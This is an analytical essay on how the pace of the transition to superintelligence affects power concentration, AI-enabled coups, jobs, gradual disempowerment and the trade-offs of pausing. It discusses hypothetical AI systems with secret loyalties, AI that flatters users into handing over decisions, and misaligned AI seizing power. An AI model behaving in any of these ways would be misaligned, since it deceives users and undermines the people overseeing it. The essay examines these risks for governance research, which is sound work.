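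The gap could close if the rival stole the leader's model or a government seized both companies. If capability means how much work an equal number of chips can do, a rival with one-eighth of the leader's capability could also catch up by using eight times as many chips. The gap would also close if growth reached a ceiling, because the rival would reach it three months after the leader. The leader would then have only a few months to turn its software into lasting control over other countries, and building weapons or factories takes time.

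A country might also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world. This is mildly reassuring, but the United States had very few bombs at first and couldn't have been sure of winning. An AI developer might believe it could win without killing anybody, which would make the temptation stronger.

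Slow growth makes it much harder for one developer to dominate, because several stay close together. *AI in 2025*, a review by the research organisation FAR.AI, says it is good that the leading companies overtook one another throughout that year, because this prevents a concentration of power. It adds that for many risks, people are only as safe as the least safe model.

A long transition with many developers also creates many chances for an accident. If 20 developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 87 percent. If they learned enough to halve their individual risks each year, the ten-year risk would fall to about 33 percent. Even with that learning, the gradual transition in this example would be more dangerous than a sudden one in which one careful developer took a single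 10 percent risk.

### How a few people could seize power

A small group might also use advanced AI to take over its own country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader whose drones and administrative systems ran on obedient AI would not face such refusals.

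Davidson and colleagues are particularly worried about whom such systems would obey. An army's AI might follow its commander's orders even when they broke the law. Developers could also give an AI a secret loyalty that testers wouldn't easily detect. For example, a company's chief executive could have a model trained to serve him and then sell it to the army. If this model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to all of them.

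The speed of the transition matters most if a group has exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at developing weapons, planning, persuading people or hacking. Suppose a president has AI that is a year ahead of anything available to the courts and the opposition. If AI were improving slowly, they might still work out what he was planning, but if it were improving fast, they might learn of the plan only after it had succeeded.

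But a gradual transition doesn't rule out a seizure of power. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), a summary of an interview with Davidson, describes routes besides a military coup. A private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power, which could take years. He might replace officials one department at a time, and each replacement would save money and look reasonable.

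The people who attempted a coup might not keep power. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use people to control it. This would make it easier for a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from theirs, to seize power for itself.

### Work and income

A profession with a million jobs might lose 30,000 people to retirement each year and hire 30,000 newcomers to replace them. If AI reduces the demand for their work by 2 percent in a year, employers need 20,000 fewer people, and they can hire 10,000 newcomers instead of 30,000 without dismissing anyone. If demand falls by 20 percent in a year, employers need 200,000 fewer people, so they hire no newcomers and dismiss 170,000 people.

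A slow fall in demand therefore affects young people first, and much of it happens without redundancies. American evidence roughly fits this pattern. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied payroll records and reported in 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other jobs since late 2022. Young software developers and customer service agents were among those affected. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

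AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose. The study tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm. AI could also explain the pattern, since newcomers do more of the routine work that AI can now do, while experienced staff supply the judgement it still lacks. But the pattern can't show whether demand for experienced staff will fall later, or how quickly.

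Young people who are never hired get less attention than people who all lose their jobs in the same month. Economists have estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011, and government benefits made up for only a small part of the income lost in the towns it hit hardest. The country lost more than 20 million jobs in April 2020 alone, but Congress had already added $600 a week to unemployment benefits by the end of March. An abrupt loss of jobs to AI might bring a similarly quick response.

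That response was possible partly because almost everyone expected the pandemic to end. Paying 20 million people $600 a week would cost about $620 billion a year, and the payments would have to continue indefinitely if AI had permanently replaced those workers. A sudden fall in wages would also reduce tax revenue and leave many people unable to pay their mortgages. AI might generate enough wealth to cover all of this, but governments would have to be able to tax it.

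Some people expect the labour market to replace lost jobs with new ones. Koçak and colleagues compared Altman with the investor Ray Dalio and found that both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go mainly to a few people, whether the losses will correct themselves without government action, and how to weigh the benefits of the change against stability. The speed of the transition affects whether the losses can correct themselves. A bookkeeper who loses her job can spend two years training as a nurse if nurses will still be needed when she finishes. If AI and robots improve faster than she can retrain, there may be no occupation worth training for.

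A gradual transition could lead to the same outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI spreads through the economy, displaces people from paid work and eventually leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Because no single agent or event causes this, preventing it would mostly involve managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

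### Losing influence without a moment to resist

People would lose more than wages if nobody needed their work. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people in order to thrive. Employers have had to attract workers. States have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have had reason to educate them and listen to their complaints. Britain, for instance, gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after millions of them had fought in the First World War.

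If AI can do all of this more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to look after people. In a country where taxes on AI companies had replaced taxes on wages as the main source of government revenue, the finance minister could raise more money by building power stations for data centres than by improving schools. If she refused, the companies would move to a country that was willing to build them. Voters could object, but most of what they read would come from AI systems that argued persuasively for the power stations. The same pressure applies throughout society, and Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions and people who resist it to lose out to those who don't.

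People normally use one part of society to correct another, for example by asking the state to restrain companies. That becomes harder if the state depends on the companies. There might also be no day on which people could see they were losing control, even though each step was public and legal.

Davidson gives several replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. People can own capital even if they no longer earn wages. If AI systems can't own property, all the income from their work goes to people, and if AI systems can own property, governments can tax them. People with money can also choose what to read and watch, which gives them influence over culture. He therefore expects a small number of owners, executives and officials to stay powerful. If AI does what its users want, he guesses that all of humanity losing power is about a tenth as likely as either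 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

He makes a good case that somebody would stay in charge, but this wouldn't help most people much. According to the Federal Reserve, the wealthiest tenth of American households own close to 90 percent of the shares that households hold. Someone who has always lived on wages would lose economic power in either version.

Even the owners might have less control than they seem to. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. A shareholder could own a company in the same way while its AI managers made every important decision. The comparison is limited because English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and his son James II fled in 1688.

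Davidson also thinks people can wait to deal with gradual disempowerment, because they will understand the problem better once it begins and may have powerful AI to help them. By contrast, by the time anyone notices a coup or an AI takeover, it may be too late to stop it. This is a good reason to work on the sudden dangers first, but it assumes that people will still be able and willing to act later.

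He describes how that could fail. In this scenario, about twenty companies sell AI that is increasingly good at flattering its users. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more decisions, and take warnings as an attack on their status. A shrinking minority still insists on AI that tells them unpleasant truths. Davidson finds this story more convincing than he expected, but less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power. He also objects to treating every handover of decisions as a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI that reliably served their interests might do better.

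In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would put up so little resistance. He complains that such scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that makes them better. He thinks they leave out social conflict and rely on technological determinism. He agrees with the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

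One example of such resistance is the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike, which lasted 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the strike worked because the studios needed writers. If the studios could have made equally popular films without them, a strike of any length would have cost the studios nothing. Jedlička is therefore probably right that people will resist. Kulveit and colleagues are probably also right that resistance gets weaker the longer people wait, so it is most likely to succeed early, when many people still think it unnecessary.

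Jedlička also suggests that society could change suddenly even if the technology didn't. He calls this a "social singularity", a break that people cause because they expect the technological one. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Suppose students start to believe that AI will soon replace accountants. They stop studying accountancy, firms can't find enough recruits, and they buy AI systems they would otherwise have considered too unreliable. Accountants might then disappear within a few years, even though the technology is improving slowly.

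### Preparing without knowing the speed

A sudden transition could also go well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a century of progress in a decade could bring much longer healthy lives and enormous wealth, and they don't claim it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. If developers had already made AI reliably safe and several institutions shared control of it, people might get these benefits without anyone seizing power. The outcome would depend heavily on such preparation, because there would be little time for it once the transition began.

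Some people hope that once they have a superintelligence that does what they intend, they can leave all the other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arise before then, and that some solutions will no longer be available by then. For example, two countries that don't know which will build superintelligence first might both agree to share its benefits. Once one is clearly going to win, it has much less reason to agree. This would also happen in a gradual transition, though the countries would have longer to negotiate.

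Some preparations would help at either speed, unlike a three-year retraining scheme, which is useful only if jobs disappear slowly, or an emergency hotline, which is useful mainly if events move fast. One such preparation is to make support depend on events instead of dates. American states already extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment passes a certain level, so Congress doesn't have to vote each time. A similar rule could increase payments as AI reduced employment. In a gradual transition, it might take effect very late unless it counted young people who never found a first job as well as people who lost one.

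Governments can also avoid depending on one company. Davidson and colleagues recommend that they buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that developers check their models for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with more than one group. In a sudden transition, these measures would make it harder for a few people to use an ability that nobody else had. In a gradual one, a government with several suppliers could refuse the demands of any one of them. Sharing also adds risk, because each additional group with access gives somebody another chance to steal or misuse the system. Giving courts, legislators and outside auditors access would be much safer than releasing the system to everyone, and would still let them check what the government was doing.

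These institutions would also need to be able to use what they were given. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove unnecessary obstacles to officials' use of advanced AI, and to test tools for forecasting and decision-making before an intelligence explosion begins. A judge who had used an AI adviser for years would know roughly when to distrust it, while one who first used it during a crisis would probably either ignore it or believe everything it said.

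Broader ownership of AI would protect people's incomes at either speed. Norway has put its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1990s, and Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil since 1982. A government could build up a similar fund of shares in AI companies. If wages fell slowly, the fund's dividends could gradually replace them, and if wages fell suddenly, people would already own part of what had replaced their work. But the fund would depend on the state to protect it, and Kulveit and colleagues see this weakness in any income that doesn't come from work. Norway was a stable democracy that relied on its taxpayers long before it found oil in 1969. A country that waited until it no longer needed its citizens' taxes might find it much harder to create such a fund.

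## What would be gained and lost by deciding the pace on purpose?

A wealth fund takes decades to build and a competent regulator takes years, so many people who want to prepare for superintelligence also want to slow it down. A deliberate transition could give them time, a say in the outcome and a chance to stop. Whether it would be worth the delay depends on how people would use the time and what they would lose by waiting.

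### What the extra time could buy

The most obvious gain is time for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. In the model, the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and uses as an illustration, not an estimate. If the laboratory stops for a year at the start and moves its capability researchers' chips to safety research, the chance falls to 15 percent, because what it learns in that year makes every later stage almost 90 percent less dangerous.

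This depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it produced nothing, stretching the 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models without understanding them any better.

Institutions could use the time as well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that during a long moratorium, societies could adapt to lost jobs and new weapons while scientists kept using narrow AI in biology and medicine. The moratorium could end once people had good reason to believe that further development wouldn't cause a catastrophe, though that might not happen quickly.

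Someone who controls the pace can also respond to bad news. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, or dangerous, with an 80 percent chance. Launching it untested carries a 42.5 percent risk of catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models independent tests, each of which a system is as likely to fail as it is to cause a catastrophe if launched. Under that assumption, the estimated risk falls to 18 percent after one pass and to under 6 percent after three in a row. But these tests are useful only if someone will hold back a system that fails. In an undirected transition, a company whose system failed could stop, but its rivals would carry on.

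### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom's paper is mainly about the harm of delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

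He counts only the interests of people alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, with a risk *x* of killing everyone, would then increase life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If successful superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

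Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. In his model, people die at a constant rate *m₀* = 1/40 a year before launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 afterwards. The risk at launch starts at *p₀* and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. Waiting a little longer raises the chance that the launch succeeds but lowers each person's chance of living to see it. Life expectancy is highest when these effects balance, at:

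t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth every year. Then r = −ln 0.9 = 0.105, the expression in square brackets is 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Waiting one more year would raise the chance of success by 2.3 percent of its value, but about 2.5 percent of people would die in that year. Life expectancy is about 910 years with this wait and 700 with an immediate launch.

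*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait for many other combinations:

| Risk falls each year by | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only if the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very fast, the safety work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little.

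However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1/40 a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year, over three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people who can expect to live another 40 years are unlikely to die in the next ten. With the actual death rate, about 0.8 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of 20 years instead of 9.4. Under his other assumptions, the right wait is somewhere between the two, because today's population would die faster as it aged.

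Bostrom doesn't claim that his paper settles what governments should do, and it leaves out future generations, which he had considered earlier. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the chance of at least ten trillion human lives. He still considered reducing the risk of extinction more important than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of ten million years would waste 1 percent of that time or less. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years.

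The two papers are consistent because their calculations include different people. In the example with a 50 percent initial risk, someone who cared equally about all possible future lives would wait longer than 9.4 years to launch. If civilisation could last a billion years and safety kept improving by a tenth each year, they would wait about 170 years.

Even that patient planner would have to consider dangers besides AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence might prevent catastrophes caused by engineered diseases, for example. Delay reduces total risk only if the danger from AI is large compared with these other dangers. If those other dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove them, the best wait in the example would fall from 170 years to about 38.

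Researchers disagree about when to pause almost as much as about how long to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study a finished AGI, so he often favours hurrying towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Gan finds that an immediate pause works best if safety research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay useful. Waiting helps appreciably only if later research is more productive and early results go out of date, in which case the best time to start a year's pause is about nine months into the 18-month period.

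In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. His reaction is understandable, since companies that are already racing could easily quote the half of Bostrom's advice that suits them. They would need a long lead to follow the other half.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause in training wouldn't necessarily stop factories from making chips. If unused computing power, called overhang, accumulated during the pause, developers could use all of it when the pause ended, and AI might then improve suddenly.

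Suppose the chips available for training quadruple every year, and governments freeze the size of the largest permitted training run for two years. The table shows the largest possible run, as a multiple of today's:

| Time from now | No freeze | Freeze, chips accumulate | Freeze, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Just before 2 years | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after 2 years | 16 | 16 | 1 |
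| 3 years | 64 | 64 | 4 |

If chips accumulate during a freeze, developers can make a sixteenfold jump in one day when it ends. They don't reach any level sooner than they would have without the freeze, but they lose the two years they would have spent learning from the systems in between.

The jump disappears if the stock of chips stops growing, or if governments lift the limit gradually, even if warehouses are full of unused chips. They could, for instance, let the largest run quadruple each year after the freeze. Governments could arrange either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses limiting the supply of chips and having a government buy most of the advanced ones for a reserve, which it could release slowly.

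Better algorithms can accumulate too. If they make the same hardware three times as effective each year, developers could make a ninefold jump after two years without new chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that limiting computing power alone probably wouldn't slow such progress dramatically.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculates that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing. This estimate of the overhang looks far too high. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would buy about 3.4 times as much after three years. Most growth in computing comes from higher spending, and investors would probably spend less on chips if they couldn't use them to train new models. They would still buy some, because customers would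 still want to use the existing models.

History offers little support for the worry. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search of several hundred graphs of technical progress that found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly rose between 1939 and 1963 because of the Second World War and its aftermath, then rose sharply when drivers got jet engines. Governments also rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and talented people leave a field that might be banned again. But few of these technologies were paused by outside forces, so the search doesn't show that AI would behave the same way.

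A pause followed by faster progress might reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing from it. The laboratory waits with a fairly harmless model, then uses its extra chips to get through the dangerous stages more quickly. After about month 13, the model is so dangerous that pausing raises the risk instead. This assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on how much stronger it is, not on how fast the laboratory gets there. People who worry about overhang think speed itself is dangerous, because nobody has time to notice what is going wrong.

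### Less careful rivals

Suppose a careful developer would certainly build superintelligence first, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A year's pause would cut that risk to 10 percent but might let a careless rival, whose risk is 40 percent, build it first. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival's chance of building it first is below one third.

A leader that stops may stay ahead for longer than its original head start. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a rival country six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. At first, over 80 percent of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Companies in the same country might catch up much faster, since they have similar chips and hire one another's staff.

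Rules that make the leader safer can raise the risk to the world if the rival keeps racing. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk can have this effect, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous stage.

If both countries stopped, the pause would get harder to sustain over time, because chips keep accumulating and a country that cheats can catch up faster. In Gan's example, a secret programme started at the beginning of the pause would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier, but one started two years later would need under six. Inspectors therefore have to work harder to catch it in time, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. The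 exact months mean little because Gan assumed the payoffs, but the example shows that negotiators would need to limit chips as well as training if they wanted a pause to last.

### The power to enforce a limit

To stop people from building superintelligence, an agency would need to know what they are doing with their computers. Bostrom fears that a strong enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarianism. A government might also exempt its own army, which would move AI research into secret military programmes and make a coup easier.

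He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but, at each moment, prefers to wait a little longer. AI Impacts likewise observes that governments find it easier to introduce rules than to repeal them. This makes a sudden rebound after a pause less likely and an endless pause more likely.

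Enforcement can start narrow, because inspectors who check chip factories and data centres have no reason to read anyone's messages, but it might not stay that way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unregistered. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, one chip could do the work of those 16 after about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to watch the owners of individual chips, unless the treaty's limits on research had slowed the improvement. Enforcing those limits would need a different kind of surveillance.

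Negotiators could limit the danger by giving inspectors no AI of their own, letting courts review their searches, and ending the agency's powers every few years unless several countries voted to renew them. But with an automatic end date, one country could let the limit lapse when it was most needed. These safeguards would be easier to maintain for a three-year limit than for a permanent one. An undirected transition could also concentrate power, because a company or president with far better AI than anyone else could become much more powerful than an inspectorate.

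### Who may decide for everyone?

Knowing the best launch date wouldn't give someone the right to choose it. Bostrom's heart patient can consider the odds and consent to surgery, but a developer who launched superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, hardly any of whom had consented. At a 19 percent risk, the level at which launching is optimal in the worked example of Bostrom's model, the expected number of deaths would be about 1.5 billion.

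Knowing more than other people doesn't give someone the right to set the pace, just as a surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's permission. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, who argues that one can accept that experts have expertise and still deny that it gives them political authority.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) describes how essays by AI leaders, including Amodei, present continued suffering among the world's most vulnerable people as the consequence of not going ahead. This shifts some of the burden of justification from the companies to their critics. The suffering is real, but nobody has asked those people whether they want to take the risk, and they might not get the benefits. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, argues that all of humanity would share the risks while the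 United States, China or both kept most of the benefits.

Supporters of a halt also have a problem with consent. If 80 percent of people voted to stop for 20 years, a 75-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who voted against it would probably die before the halt ended. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so the majority may be protecting comfortable lives at the expense of miserable ones.

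The majority could answer that a halt leaves her with an illness she already had, while a launch would expose other people to a danger they had refused. American law lets some dying patients try unapproved drugs, but it wouldn't let them try one that might also kill their neighbors. This answer is strong if the risk is 20 percent but poor if it is one in a billion. The majority would also owe her something, such as generous funding for narrow medical AI that could continue during the halt.

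Unanimous consent is impossible, because it would give each of eight billion people a veto. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Public Constitutional AI", in which the public would help write the documents that govern how companies train their models. Companies such as Anthropic already publish documents of this kind, but publication alone does not give the public a part in writing them.

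Ireland's handling of abortion offers a model for deciding hard questions. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence and made recommendations, and the country voted in 2018. A similar assembly could choose the highest risk people should accept from superintelligence and leave scientists to estimate the actual risk. But an Irish vote binds only Ireland. A worldwide vote might let a few populous countries decide for the rest, so a fair rule might require a majority of countries as well as of people, much as Switzerland requires a majority of both cantons and voters to change its constitution. No existing body could hold such a vote, and the result would have little effect unless the countries with the most advanced AI had agreed to obey it.

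### Starting an explosion on purpose

Whoever controls the pace could also choose to go as fast as possible. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises one motive, which is that if progress suddenly speeds up, the first laboratory to set off recursive self-improvement could end up effectively many years ahead.

Suppose a ruler can start an intelligence explosion today with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. After a year of safety work the risk would be 10 percent, but there would be an even chance that a rival country, with the same 10 percent risk, had got there first. The ruler values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 20 and catastrophe at 0. A farmer in a third country doesn't care who wins and values either victory at 60. Their average results are:

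| Decision | Ruler | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 70 | 42 |
| Wait a year | 54 | 54 |

The ruler starts now, even though the farmer would be better off if everyone waited. A ruler who is neither reckless nor mistaken about the risk could still make this choice. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that selfish developers should accept larger gambles than would be sensible for humanity, even if they value their own survival. Better safety techniques could therefore backfire by making such a developer confident enough to begin.

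The farmer cannot recover the loss. People downstream can sue someone who builds a dangerous dam, but no court would exist after human extinction, and a court might have no power over a ruler who had won. The developer could promise beforehand to share the gains, and other countries could demand a say in exchange for supplying chips or electricity. Both measures are useful only if other countries know what is coming.

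Ord expects that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems would let both see the danger for themselves. If one of them secretly started an intelligence explosion first, the other might never get that chance.
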